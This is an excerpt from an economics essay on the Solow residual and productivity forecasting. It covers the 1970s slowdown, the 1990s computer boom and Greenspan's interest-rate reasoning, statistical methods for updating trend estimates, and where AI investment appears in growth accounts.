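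Suppose the machines are looms, and building one used to take 100 hours of work. In the economy with cheaper machines, 100 hours now produce two looms of the old design. In the economy with better machines, 100 hours produce one new loom that does the work of two. Either way, building a given weaving capacity takes half as much labor as before. Statisticians who adjust for quality will record the same fall in the price of looms and the same growth in capital in both economies. Aggregate data therefore can't distinguish between them, but someone who inspected the looms could.

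If the statisticians count looms without adjusting for quality, the two economies look different. In the economy with cheaper looms, the residual appears in loom making, and the weavers have more capital. In the economy with better looms, the residual appears in weaving, and loom making seems to have made no progress. A forecaster who sees a large residual in weaving could then study the weavers, even though the improvement came from the people who design looms.

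In both economies the gains stop if businesses stop investing, so a forecast needs an estimate of future investment. It also needs a view on whether looms will keep getting cheaper, which depends on production methods, or better, which depends on design. Solow thought economists could quickly eliminate most of the residual by being careless about the quality of capital. He argued that crediting capital with the whole gain requires believing that whoever benefits from better machines also produced the improvement. An airline, for example, may profit from a jet engine that engineers elsewhere invented.

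### The accounting-identity critique

All of these corrections assume that the residual would measure technology if economists removed everything else. Felipe and McCombie reject this assumption and argue that the residual only restates the identity that output equals wages plus profits.

In 1974 Anwar Shaikh used invented data to show that a production function's good fit to American data proves little. His figures for output and inputs traced the word HUMBUG on a graph, and he gave them the same profit share as in Solow's 1957 article. He then applied Solow's procedure, using a standard production function with neutral technical progress, which raises output by the same proportion at every combination of capital and labor. The function fitted the invented figures extremely well.

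Solow replied that he had fitted a production function to the HUMBUG data without using the income shares, and that the fit was very poor. In his view, a production function works only if it fits the data without the shares and also gives marginal products close to what inputs earn. This is a harder test, but passing it doesn't prove that an aggregate production function exists. Franklin Fisher, Solow's colleague, simulated economies in which none existed, and an aggregate function still gave good results as long as labor's share of income was roughly constant.

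In 1987 Solow also argued that if the critique were right, it would apply to production functions estimated from physical quantities, and economists can surely learn something from those. Felipe and McCombie answer that the identity relates sums of money. No such identity relates tons of steel to hours of furnace time, so physical data can reveal the true elasticities. Their answer seems correct, and it limits the critique to data in money values, which growth accounts use.

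A better defense is that the identity between income and output holds only in current prices. In Hulten's example, an economy's output doubles while its labor and capital stay the same. Income still equals output in the second year's prices, but in the first year's prices, output has doubled while the value of inputs hasn't changed. The residual measures that difference, and the accounts don't require it to be positive. The critique therefore doesn't undermine the residual as a measure of output per unit of input.

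### Which contents should last

A forecaster who sees a residual of 2 percent needs to know how much of it will continue next year. In the table below, a component persists if it affects growth year after year. It fades if the extra growth stops but output stays at its new level. It reverses if it later changes growth by about the same amount in the opposite direction.

| Content | Effect on the residual | What to expect |
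|---|---|---|
| Rising skill that the accounts miss | Raises it | Persists while new workers are more skilled than those who retire, then fades |
| A shift toward short-lived equipment, with capital weighted by purchase price | Raises it | Fades when the mix of capital settles |
| Changes in utilization, including surplus workers | Lowers it in slumps and raises it in recoveries | Reverses |
| Market power when demand changes | Raises it in booms and lowers it in slumps | Reverses |
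| Monopoly profit counted as capital income | Lowers it if capital grows faster than labor | Persists while profits stay high and capital keeps growing faster |
| Increasing returns to scale | Raises it when inputs grow | Persists while inputs grow |
| Movement of workers to more productive industries | Raises it | Fades as fewer workers are left to move |
| Missed improvements in consumer goods | Lowers it | Persists until statisticians change their methods |
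| Missed improvements in machines | Usually raises it | Persists while machines improve and businesses keep buying them |

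## Whether past residual growth predicts future growth

A forecaster may not need to separate the residual's lasting parts from its temporary ones if its long-run average is stable enough to forecast from.

### The case for extrapolation

Abramovitz and Solow both saw signs of such stability. Abramovitz thought that any slowdown in American growth since the Civil War was due to labor and capital, because productivity had kept growing at a "steady, perhaps an accelerating, pace". Solow wrote in 1957 that the annual growth of A looked almost like "random fluctuations about a fixed mean", as Jones, López-Salido and Philippon recall in *Is Growth Additive?* (2026). He noted, however, that progress seemed slower from 1909 to 1929 than from 1930 to 1949.

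*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) reports no correlation between US TFP growth in one year and the next from 1947 to 2019. Growth averaged 1.36 percent a year over that period, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1.22 percentage points.

Suppose each year's growth is a fixed average plus independent noise. With 73 years of data, the estimated average has a standard error of 1.22/√73 ≈ 0.14 points. Over the next ten years, some of the noise will cancel out, leaving 1.22/√10 ≈ 0.39 points in the ten-year average. Together these give √(0.14² + 0.39²) ≈ 0.41 points. Without any theory of growth, we would then have a useful forecast that growth over the next decade has about a two-in-three chance of averaging between 0.95 and 1.77 percent a year.

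But it does require the average to stay fixed. The lack of year-to-year correlation is weak evidence for this, because noise this large can hide a slow drift in the average for decades.

### The slowdown after 1973

*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) reports that US labor productivity grew by about 3 percent a year through the mid-1960s and by about 1.5 percent in the 1970s. The residual also fell. Griliches cites declines in TFP growth between the 1960s and the 1970s of 2 percentage points in the United States, 3.3 in France and 4.5 in Japan.

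Productivity growth did not recover when energy prices later fell most of the way back, which is evidence against the sharp rise in oil prices as the cause of the slowdown. American industry had also been spending a smaller share of national income on R&D since the mid-1960s, which fitted the timing, but many other countries had larger slowdowns without any fall in R&D. The drop in US patents in the 1970s resulted from a budget crisis at the Patent Office, since the number of applications had hardly changed.

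Postwar growth had not lasted as hoped, and most of the residual had disappeared without explanation. "The operation was successful but the patient died," Griliches remarked. For a forecaster, this is the worst way for a residual to shrink, because nobody in 1970 could name the component that was about to decline or watch it for signs of trouble.

Griliches also suggested re-examining whether TFP had really grown so fast in the 1950s and 1960s. If those decades were the unusual ones, people who expected their growth to continue made the more ordinary mistake of treating 25 good years as normal.

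### What official forecasters expected

Edge and colleagues collected the long-run forecasts that American economists published at the time. They used labor productivity because few early forecasts of total factor productivity exist. In 1970 the president's Council of Economic Advisers put trend growth at 2.8 percent a year. It lowered that estimate to 2.4 percent in 1974, 2.1 percent in 1977, and 1.5 percent only in 1979. The Council took about five years to recognize the full size of the slowdown.

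Growth picked up again in the mid-1990s, for reasons that economists later connected with computers. For this period there are also forecasts from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which serves Congress, and from a regular survey of professional forecasters:

| Forecast made early in | CBO | Council of Economic Advisers | Professional forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
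| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 2000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 2001 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 2002 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 2004 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

*The Slowdown in Manufacturing Productivity Growth* (Syverson 2016) reports that labor productivity grew 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2015. The CBO's 1995 forecast was about 1.5 points too low, and its 2004 forecast was about 0.9 points too high. The professional forecasters missed by 1.2 and 1.3 points. Forecasters fully accepted that growth was faster only when it was about to slow down. The error sizes are approximate because the forecasts covered somewhat different periods and measures of productivity.

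Poor data explain part of the delay in recognizing the productivity acceleration of the 1990s. In January 1997 the official figure for productivity growth in 1996 was 0.7 percent. Two years later it had been revised to 2.5 percent. Economists who saw no acceleration in 1997 were reading the published numbers correctly.

### How far to move after a surprise

Even with perfect data, one good year can be noise or the start of a faster trend. Edge and colleagues describe a standard way of dividing a surprise between the two, called the Kalman filter. It assumes that growth each year equals a trend plus noise, and that the trend itself shifts a little every year. The forecaster then applies this rule:

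new trend estimate = old estimate + λ × (this year's growth − old estimate)

The weight λ depends on how much the trend usually shifts compared with the noise. If φ is the variance of the yearly trend shifts divided by the variance of the noise, then

λ = (φ/2) × (√(1 + 4/φ) − 1)

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the trend shifts have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Then φ = 0.2²/1.5² ≈ 0.018, and λ ≈ 0.12. A forecaster who estimates trend growth at 1 percent and then sees growth of 2 percent should raise the estimate to only 1.12 percent. If growth stays at 2 percent, the estimate reaches 1.33 percent after three years, 1.49 after five and 1.74 after ten.

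The rule's slow response is useful when a surprise doesn't last. Starting from a trend of 1 percent, the rule raises its estimate to 1.36 percent after the US residual of 3.9 percent in 2021, then lowers it to 1.05 percent after the residual of −1.1 percent in 2022. Its forecast for 2022 would have been about 2.5 points too high, half the error from repeating the 2021 figure.

Edge and colleagues applied the rule with λ = 0.115 to the data available in each year to see whether real forecasters behaved like this. The estimate fell from 2.6 percent in 1970 to 1.4 in 1980, while the Council's forecast fell from 2.8 to 1.5. Between 1995 and 2001, the estimate rose by 0.8 points and the professional forecasts rose by 0.9. The rule uses only past growth, so whatever economists knew about oil prices or computers seems to have had little effect on their long-run forecasts.

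The right value of λ is very uncertain. Edge and colleagues cite one study whose 90 percent confidence interval for λ included zero. If λ were zero, the trend would never change and forecasters should ignore every surprise.

### If the trend can break suddenly

The record since 1970 looks more like a few large shifts with fairly steady growth in between than like the filter's drifting trend. Edge and colleagues mention research that found strong evidence of switching between a low and a high growth rate. A forecaster should therefore react differently than if the trend drifted.

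Suppose the trend is always either 1 or 3 percent, with a 4 percent chance each year of switching from one to the other. The noise still has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The forecaster is sure the trend was 1 percent last year, and this year growth is 3 percent. Growth of 3 percent is about 2.4 times as likely under the high trend as under the low one, so the odds of a switch rise from 4:96 to about 10:100, a probability of 9 percent. The new trend estimate is the weighted average (0.09 × 3) + (0.91 × 1) ≈ 1.2 percent.

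If growth stays at 3 percent, the two methods give quite different results. The table shows how much of the two-point rise the forecaster has added to the estimate:

| Years of 3 percent growth | Drifting trend | Sudden switches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 9% |
| 2 | 23% | 26% |
| 3 | 33% | 48% |
| 5 | 49% | 84% |

A forecaster who allows for breaks revises the forecast less after one year but much faster once evidence accumulates. A single one-point surprise gives this forecaster no information about which trend holds, because growth of 2 percent is halfway between the two trends and equally likely under both.

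The forecaster learns faster with this method, but has to know both growth rates in advance. A forecaster in 1974 would have had to know the slow state's growth rate before living through it. The method also can't produce an estimate outside the range between those two rates. If AI raised the trend to 5 percent, the estimate would approach 3 percent and stay there.

### How long the trend remains uncertain

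*Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth* (Goto, Jacobs and van Norden, 2025) measures how quickly uncertainty about the current productivity trend shrinks over the following years. It uses 32 successive editions of the official US TFP data, published between 1995 and 2022, and a model that separates a drifting trend from business cycles and errors in the published figures.

Goto and colleagues found that the first figures for a year and all later revisions to them removed only about a fifth of the uncertainty about that year's trend. After twelve more years of data, 36 percent of the uncertainty remained. They measure uncertainty as a variance, so the margin of error, which depends on its square root, had shrunk by only 40 percent. Data on later growth reduced the uncertainty more than better data on the year itself did, but statistical agencies can't publish those data until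 the growth has happened.

The CBO has made large revisions to its estimates of past TFP growth. It first put growth in 2010, adjusted for the business cycle, at 1.2 percent, later lowered this to 0.6 percent, and in 2021 raised it to 3.0 percent. The official figure for unadjusted growth in 2010 stayed near 3 percent throughout. The estimates changed because the CBO revised its view of how far the economy had been from its normal level of activity that year.

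### One decade as a guide to the next

A simpler test is whether growth in one decade predicts growth in the next. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, calculated average US productivity growth over ten-year periods since 1948 and fitted a line relating each period to the one before. Growth in the previous decade accounted for 0.9 percent of the variation in labor productivity growth, 2.3 percent of the variation in TFP growth, and 3.0 percent after adjusting TFP for utilization. They conclude that past growth rates are poor predictors of future ones.

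Their equation for TFP is roughly

growth in the next decade = 0.91 + (0.14 × growth in the last decade)

The equation gives a forecast of 0.98 percent a year after a weak decade of 0.5 percent annual growth, and 1.19 percent after a strong decade of 2 percent. Both forecasts are close to 1 percent, so the result counts against extrapolating the last decade but not against using a long average, which is very nearly what the equation gives.

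The evidence is also limited, because the regression's 50 observations overlap and the data from 1948 to 2016 contain fewer than seven separate decades. When Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson allowed for this by grouping the errors by decade, the standard error on the 0.14 estimate was 0.24. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. A value of 0.6 would mean that when growth is above or below average in one decade, more than half of the difference carries over into the next.

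After years of weak growth, the CBO cut its ten-year forecast for annual labor productivity growth from 1.8 percent in 2016 to 1.5 percent in 2017. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Unpacking the AI-Productivity Paradox* estimates that such a difference would lower annual output by almost $600 billion after ten years, and argues that the slowdown "says nothing about future productivity growth". The regressions don't support a claim that strong. Their central estimate for labor productivity implies that a 1.5-point drop in growth in one decade should lower the forecast for the next by about 0.1 points, less than the CBO's 0.3-point cut. But the estimate is so imprecise that the larger cut was also defensible.

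### Ranges for the next 10 to 75 years

A forecaster might therefore do better to publish a range. *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions* (Müller and Watson, 2016) develops a method for horizons that are long compared with the available data. The method reduces the historical series to its average and twelve slow waves, which keeps the swings that last about a decade or longer and discards the rest. It then calculates what those swings imply about future averages, allowing for many degrees of persistence.

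They give two kinds of range. The basic range should contain the outcome two times out of three, averaged over the degrees of persistence they consider plausible. The cautious range should do so for each degree of persistence separately. For US TFP growth after 2014, in percent a year:

| Years ahead | Basic range | Cautious range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 to 1.8 | 0.1 to 1.8 |
| 25 | 0.5 to 1.8 | −0.2 to 1.9 |
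| 50 | 0.6 to 1.8 | −0.4 to 2.2 |
| 75 | 0.6 to 1.8 | −0.6 to 2.4 |

The basic range hardly narrows after 25 years, and the cautious one widens. If growth were a fixed average plus independent noise, both would become much narrower at long horizons as good and bad years canceled out. Over fifty years, growth of 0.6 percent a year raises productivity by 35 percent, while 1.8 percent raises it by 144 percent. A pension system could be well funded at the higher rate and insolvent at the lower one, and there is still a one-in-three chance of an outcome outside the range.

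Müller and Watson also tested their method on trends that break. They simulated 65 years of data resembling US labor productivity, with large breaks about once a decade, and forecast the next 32 years or so. The forecast ranges were meant to contain the outcome 67 percent of the time. The basic range did so 58 percent of the time, and the cautious range 67 percent. So a method can allow for breaks like those of the past without predicting their timing, but it has to give a wider range.

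Real data give similar results for forecasts up to about 25 years ahead. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2024), Lunsford and West tested six forecasting methods on about 150 years of data, including labor productivity in 18 countries. Starting with 48 years of data, they forecast average growth over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then moved forward a year and repeated this until the data ran out. Productivity growth in one year was only weakly correlated with growth in the next, typically at about 0.1.

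For productivity and other variables without strong trends, a simple formula based on the latest year and the long-run average worked reasonably well. Its ranges were meant to contain 68 percent of outcomes. In half of the tests, they contained 61 to 80 percent at ten years and 53 to 78 percent at 25 years. At 50 years, none of the six methods was reliable, including a version of Müller and Watson's, though the US Social Security Administration has to make projections for 75 years. The lower rows of the table above therefore deserve less trust than the upper ones.

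### Constant percentages or constant amounts

Philippon argues that TFP grows by constant amounts, much as a child might grow by six centimeters a year rather than by 5 percent. Nearly everyone who extrapolates the residual assumes instead that TFP tends to grow by a constant percentage.

If US TFP is set at 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.025 each year since. That was 2.5 percent growth at first, but only 1.25 percent by 1987, when TFP had doubled, and 1 percent by 2007. On this view, much of the slowdown occurred because a constant increase is a smaller percentage of a higher level, and people who expected postwar percentages to continue should have extrapolated the annual increase instead.

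Philippon tested both assumptions by using data up to each year to forecast later TFP. Assuming that TFP grows by constant amounts, the typical error in postwar US forecasts was 4.5 percent of TFP after ten years and 6.3 percent after twenty. Assuming constant percentage growth, the errors were 5.9 and 10.0 percent. Switching from constant percentages to constant amounts therefore cuts the typical ten-year error in annual growth from about 0.6 to 0.45 percentage points, which is still about a third of average growth.

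A chance slowdown in growth probably doesn't explain why constant amounts forecast TFP better than constant percentages. Philippon simulated 5,000 economies in which TFP grew by a constant percentage plus noise. Constant amounts won by as much as in the actual data in only 2 percent of them, or 4 percent of those that had a slowdown. These simulations don't include an economy whose percentage trend suddenly fell in 1973, which is the more serious alternative. But Jones and colleagues tried versions of both models with two breaks at unknown dates, and constant amounts still forecast better.

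They also started with only a 10 percent probability on growth by constant amounts and updated it as the data came in. The probability stayed near 10 percent until the 1970s and has since risen close to 100 percent, apart from a short dip during the productivity boom around 2000. Results are similar for most of the 23 countries in the same data set, which include the United States. The result for China is ambiguous because its TFP went from stagnation to rapid growth around 1980.

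The choice makes a large difference to a forecast even without any special effect from AI. If TFP rises by a constant amount each year, its growth rate is about 0.8 percent now and falls to 0.7 percent by 2051, for a total gain of 21 percent over 25 years. If TFP instead grows at the postwar average of 1.36 percent a year, the total gain is 40 percent. Someone who measures AI's effect as growth above the baseline would therefore find a larger effect with the first baseline than with the second, from the same data.

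Assuming that TFP grows by constant amounts doesn't remove the problem of breaks either. With TFP set at 1 in 1890, Jones and colleagues estimate that it rose by about 0.02 a year until the 1930s and by about 0.07 a year by 1950. Philippon links this change to the large-scale use of electricity. Neither assumption would have let anyone forecast the change from earlier data, and both gave forecasts for the 1950s that were much too low.

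## The 1990s computer boom: growth noticed before it was explained

Forecasters also failed to foresee the productivity boom of the 1990s, although they already knew the technology behind it. In July 1987 Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Computers seemed to be a cause of growth, but there was no growth to match, and economists came to call this the productivity paradox. It reversed the puzzle of the 1950s, when they had growth without a known cause.

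### Explanations of the productivity paradox

One explanation was that computers were still a very small part of business capital. In 1991–95 the stock of computer hardware in US businesses grew by 17.5 percent a year but earned only 1.4 percent of income. Hardware therefore added about 0.24 percentage points a year to growth (0.014 × 17.5), according to *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000). The two Federal Reserve economists first made this argument in 1994, when they blamed the paradox on unrealistic expectations.

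Bad price data also hid some of the gains. Until 1986, the US national accounts treated computer prices as constant. The new official index introduced that year showed them falling by about 15 percent a year or more. Griliches reports that this change produced about a third of the apparent recovery in manufacturing productivity in the 1980s. The slowdown lasted longest in construction, finance and other services, where output is hardest to measure.

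The economist Paul David thought that the gains from computers would come late, as they had with electricity. His argument persuaded Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, or Fed) from 1987 to 2006. Greenspan explained in *Technological advances and productivity* (1996) that steam-powered factories tended to be tall and narrow, to suit the engine and its belts. Putting electric motors into these buildings brought little gain. Manufacturing productivity accelerated only a generation later, after firms had built factories that spread out horizontally.

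These explanations lead to different forecasts. If businesses owned too few computers, the contribution of computers to growth should rise as businesses buy more. If statisticians had missed the gains, growth was already higher than the figures showed. If firms had yet to reorganize, the gains would come later, but nobody knew when.

### What Greenspan inferred in 1996

By August 1996 US unemployment was down to 5.1 percent, and hourly pay was rising faster than a year earlier. In the past this had usually pushed up prices. But inflation without food and energy had edged lower, and profit margins were high. Productivity is linked to these figures by definition:

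growth of output per hour = growth of hourly pay − growth of prices − growth of labor's share of income

Suppose hourly pay rises by 4 percent and prices by 2 percent, while labor's share of income falls by 0.5 percent because profits are rising faster. Output per hour must then have grown by 4 − 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 percent. If the official figure is 1 percent, at least one of the four numbers is wrong.

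Greenspan reasoned in much the same way, according to *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth (1985-2003)* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2010), which draws on transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the body that sets US interest rates. In March 1997, for example, he argued that productivity in nonfinancial corporations must be growing about as fast as pay, because labor costs per unit of output weren't rising and profits were strong. The national accounts measured output both by adding up spending and by adding up income, and the two results conflicted. Oliner and Sichel estimated that the income measure had grown about half a percentage point a year faster since 1995, but the official productivity figures used the spending measure.

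Greenspan also doubted the figures for services. Measured productivity was rising quickly in manufacturing but barely growing in the economy as a whole, which implied that it was doing badly elsewhere. At his request, the Fed economists Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman examined the data by sector. According to the official figures, productivity in unincorporated service businesses had fallen by about half a percent a year for two decades, which they thought unlikely.

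On September 24, 1996, the FOMC discussed the same negative trend, found it "implausible" and concluded that productivity was probably growing faster than reported, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (1996). It left its interest rate at 5.25 percent. A "substantial minority" of members favored tighter policy in the second half of that year, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026).

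However, the argument about services doesn't show that productivity growth had recently accelerated, because the error had lasted twenty years. Corrado and Slifman found no such acceleration in the data. The political magazine The American Prospect makes the related objection that statistics that understate productivity growth also understate output growth, so correcting them doesn't show that the economy has room to grow faster. An article in The Boston Globe, however, raised the possibility that the error was growing over time, which would have hidden a real acceleration.

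Fed officials had heard the argument in 1986, when Governor Wayne Angell told the FOMC that the manufacturing figures implied falling productivity in services. He doubted that anyone could measure services productivity. The Fed's staff kept its estimate of trend productivity growth near 1.25 percent a year. Later data put average growth in the 1980s at 1.4 percent, close to the staff's estimate.

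In December 1995 Greenspan called his view a hypothesis that nobody could confirm for "probably five to ten years". In a 1996 speech he blamed the weak figures on both bad data and slow adoption, but only gains that firms had already made could be holding down prices that year. He also had no Solow residual for the period, since even in February 2000 the official series ended in 1997.

The first official figures showed labor productivity growth slowing from 3.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 1995 to 0.4 percent in the following year. The revised figures show it rising from 1.6 to 2.5 percent. Greenspan was therefore right that the first figures were wrong and that productivity growth was accelerating.

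Part of the correction came in 1999, when statisticians began to count business spending on software as investment, which added it to measured output. This and other revisions raised the figures for earlier years. Average productivity growth for 1989–95 was 0.89 percent in the data available in September 1996, 1.40 percent in February 2000 and 1.51 percent in June 2026, according to The FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026). Greenspan had complained in 1995 that economists failed to treat some business activities as capital, although his example was staff training, not software.

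### Making computers and using them

In February 2000 Oliner and Sichel published a breakdown of the acceleration. Labor productivity had grown by 1.61 percent a year in 1991–95 and by 2.66 percent in 1996–99, a difference of 1.05 percentage points:

| Source | Contribution to the acceleration (points a year) |
|---|---|
| Using computers, software and communication equipment | 0.46 |
| Residual in making computers and the chips inside them | 0.26 |
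| Residual in making other chips | 0.11 |
| Residual in the rest of the economy | 0.32 |
| Other capital | 0.04 |
| Skills of the workforce | −0.13 |

Using information technology and making computers together account for 0.72 points, or about two-thirds.

To calculate how much using computers contributed to growth, Oliner and Sichel needed computers' share of income. Nobody can observe that share, so they estimated it from the rental value of computers. In 1997 a personal computer had to earn 68 percent of its value a year, which included a net return of 4 percent, 30 percent for depreciation and 34 percent for the fall in computer prices. A $1,000 computer therefore counted as producing $680 of income a year. This figure assumes that businesses invested sensibly. If they wasted much of the money, as Greenspan thought they inevitably did, using computers contributed less and the unexplained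 residual was larger.

They used prices to estimate the contribution from making computers. Chip prices were falling much faster than the prices of chip makers' inputs, and firms can survive that only if they get more out of those inputs. On this basis, they estimated that the residual in chip making rose from 23 percent a year in 1991–95 to 45 percent in 1996–99. Chips made up only 0.9 percent of business output by value, but the productivity gains in making them added about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth (0.009 × 45). Weak demand during the crises in Asia and Latin America could also have pushed chip prices down, but it should have narrowed profit margins as well, and those of Intel, the largest chip maker, widened from 20 percent of sales in 1990–95 to 25 percent in 1996–99.

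Online trade was too small to explain much of the remaining 0.32 points, although popular accounts of the boom often credit the internet. Oliner and Sichel took a high estimate of online sales in 1999, $135 billion, and assumed that selling online cut costs by 10 percent. The saving would be about $15 billion, or 0.2 percent of business output, which is about 0.05 points a year when spread over four years.

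Other economists reached quite different estimates of computers' contribution. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh estimated in 2000 that using computer hardware added 0.36 percentage points a year to output growth in 1996–98, up from 0.17 in 1974–95. Oliner and Sichel's figures for the same periods were 0.58 and 0.27. Both pairs found that the contribution had roughly doubled, but the increase was 0.19 points in Jorgenson and Stiroh's estimates and 0.31 in Oliner and Sichel's. Jorgenson and Stiroh counted the services of owner-occupied homes and consumer durables as output, which makes business computers a smaller part of the economy. They also assumed that new equipment takes a year to become productive.

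Michael Kiley, another Fed economist, assumed that installing computers disrupts a firm's normal work. In his model, the disruption outweighed the benefits, so computers lowered growth by 0.27 percentage points a year between 1985 and 1998. Oliner and Sichel thought this overstated the disruption from installation, because computers need a lot of support even after firms have installed them.

### Robert Gordon's skeptical reading

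Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, attributed much of the acceleration to the business cycle. In 1999, after adjusting for the cycle and for changes in price statistics, he found that trend productivity growth had risen by only about 0.3 percentage points, and that all of this rise came from making computers rather than using them.

Gordon's estimate for computer makers is easy to reproduce. In the revised data, their labor productivity grew by 25.1 percent a year before 1995 and 35.1 percent a year after, while their share of business output rose from 0.9 to 1.5 percent. Their contribution therefore rose by (0.015 × 35.1) − (0.009 × 25.1) ≈ 0.3 points. Oliner and Sichel's estimate was almost the same, so the dispute was about the rest of the economy. When Gordon repeated his calculation with the revised data, he found that the trend had risen by 0.5 points, which left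 0.2 points for other causes.

The 2001 recession was a good test of whether the 1990s productivity gains were purely cyclical, because gains from a boom should reverse when demand falls. Anderson and Kliesen (2011) report in *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* that productivity growth increased instead. Later data confirmed that the trend had risen. The recession was strong evidence against a purely cyclical boom, but it couldn't show that the higher trend would last.

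### Forecasts based on the explanation

By 2002, Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Stiroh had traced the boom to faster TFP growth in the industries that make information technology, which lowered the price of equipment and led other businesses to buy more of it. The same cause therefore appears twice in the growth accounts, as a larger residual for firms that make computers and as capital deepening for firms that use them.

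A forecast based on this account needs assumptions about how fast chips will improve and how much equipment businesses will buy. In 1996–99 the hardware stock grew by 36 percent a year and earned 1.8 percent of income, so it added a little over 0.6 points a year to output growth. If the stock's growth had returned to 17.5 percent with the same income share, the contribution would have fallen to about 0.3 points. A forecaster could have made this calculation in 2000, but it would not have shown whether the slowdown would happen.

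Oliner and Sichel suspected that a sizable part of the boost from information technology would last for several more years, though they said nobody could be certain. In his March 2000 speech *The revolution in information technology*, Greenspan (2000) gave faster productivity growth much of the credit for the strong economy. Computerworld (2000) reported that he said of new technology, "I see nothing to suggest that these opportunities will peter out" soon.

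For a few years they were right. But after 2004 average labor productivity growth fell by 1.5 percentage points, to less than before the boom. Oliner and Sichel had credited 0.72 points of the earlier acceleration to using information technology and making computers. Losing all of that gain would explain only about half of the decline. Either computers came to contribute less than they had in the early 1990s, or something else weakened as well. Growth accounts don't show which happened, because they place most of the slowdown in the residual.

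Later research also weakened part of the explanation. In 2014 Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found little evidence of faster productivity growth after the late 1990s in manufacturing industries that used information technology heavily.

Because forecasters knew the cause of the boom, they had good reasons to expect it to outlast a recession, and they knew to watch chip prices and investment. They still didn't know how many years the growth would last, and they raised their published forecasts by about as much as past growth alone would have suggested.

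### Interest rates: good judgment or luck?

The 1996 decision to hold interest rates turned out better than the long-run forecasts did. Unemployment fell to 3.8 percent by April 2000, and inflation stayed below 2 percent for 17 months in 1997–99 (Wiseman 2026, *’90s nostalgia seizes the Fed and White House*). The research group CEPR attributes almost all of the rise in inflation in 1999 and 2000 to oil prices.

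Nearly all FOMC members could support waiting for more information without being sure about productivity, because they expected any rise in inflation to be small and gradual. Suppose that raising rates during a real productivity boom does three times as much harm as waiting when there is no boom. If p is the probability of a boom, waiting is better when 3p is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is above 25 percent. A hypothesis can therefore be too uncertain for a ten-year forecast but still likely enough to justify waiting.

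The Fed was also fairly cautious. It didn't cut rates as inflation fell, and it raised them by a quarter of a point in March 1997. Its inflation-adjusted rate was about 3 percent that year, close to the peak it reached during the 1994–95 increases.

But inflation might have stayed low without faster productivity growth. Wiseman notes that countries were lowering trade barriers and immigration was surging. Greenspan had also attributed wage restraint to workers' fear of losing their jobs, an explanation he dropped in February 1999. The argument about mismeasured services had not been a reliable sign of an acceleration in 1986. Holding rates was a sound decision because the Fed could easily reverse it, but its success is weak evidence that Greenspan could tell a real acceleration from a false one.

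Even a correct diagnosis of faster productivity growth left open how the Fed should set interest rates. Faster productivity growth raises share prices, consumer spending and investment, and can do so before supply catches up. In 1998 the Fed's staff estimated that faster productivity growth would hold down inflation only temporarily. From mid-1999 the Fed raised its rate from 4.75 to 6.5 percent in less than a year, while productivity was still growing fast. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, pointed out in 2026 that Greenspan had used productivity growth as a reason not to raise rates, rather than as a reason to cut them.

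## Where AI's contribution appears in growth accounts

In the 1990s, computers appeared in growth accounts as capital in the firms that used them and as part of the residual in the firms that made them. AI's contribution is spread across more entries, and some of its effects don't appear in the accounts. Growth caused by AI can therefore rise without growth in the residual rising, and vice versa.

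### Two economies with the same growth

In a hypothetical economy, capital earns 40 percent of income and labor 60 percent. Capital grows by 3 percent a year, hours by 1 percent, and the residual is 1 percent, so output grows by (0.4 × 3) + (0.6 × 1) + 1 = 2.8 percent.

Now suppose businesses buy large amounts of AI equipment, and capital growth rises from 3 to 8 percent. This adds 0.4 × 5 = 2 percentage points to output growth. If the new equipment earns exactly what it adds to output, the residual doesn't change.

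A second economy has the same starting figures, but nobody in it uses AI. Its firms have kept surplus workers through a slump, and when orders return, the residual rises by 2 points.

| Contribution to growth (points a year) | Before | AI investment boom | Recovery without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 1.2 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Labor | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Residual | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Output growth | 2.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

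Labor productivity grows by 3.8 percent in both cases, but the residuals differ. Anyone who used the residual to measure AI's effect would misidentify the economy in which AI contributed more.

Neither growth rate is safe to extrapolate. The recovery ends once the surplus workers are busy. In the AI boom, capital grows about 3 percentage points a year faster than output, so after ten years there is about 35 percent more capital per unit of output. If capital's share of income stays at 40 percent, each unit of capital then earns about a quarter less. Businesses would probably cut back on investment, unless AI equipment kept getting cheaper or better.

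### Equipment and purchased services

Statisticians count chips, servers and data center buildings as capital, along with software and research. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth*, finds that capital deepening added about 0.3 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth in 2010–19 and about 0.9 points a year from 2023 to mid-2025. These figures should include AI equipment, but they cover all kinds of capital, so they can't show how much of the increase is due to AI.

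In the 1990s, improvements in manufacturing computer hardware raised the US residual. The United States now imports most of its AI hardware, so improvements in manufacturing it mainly raise the residual of the countries where the factories are.

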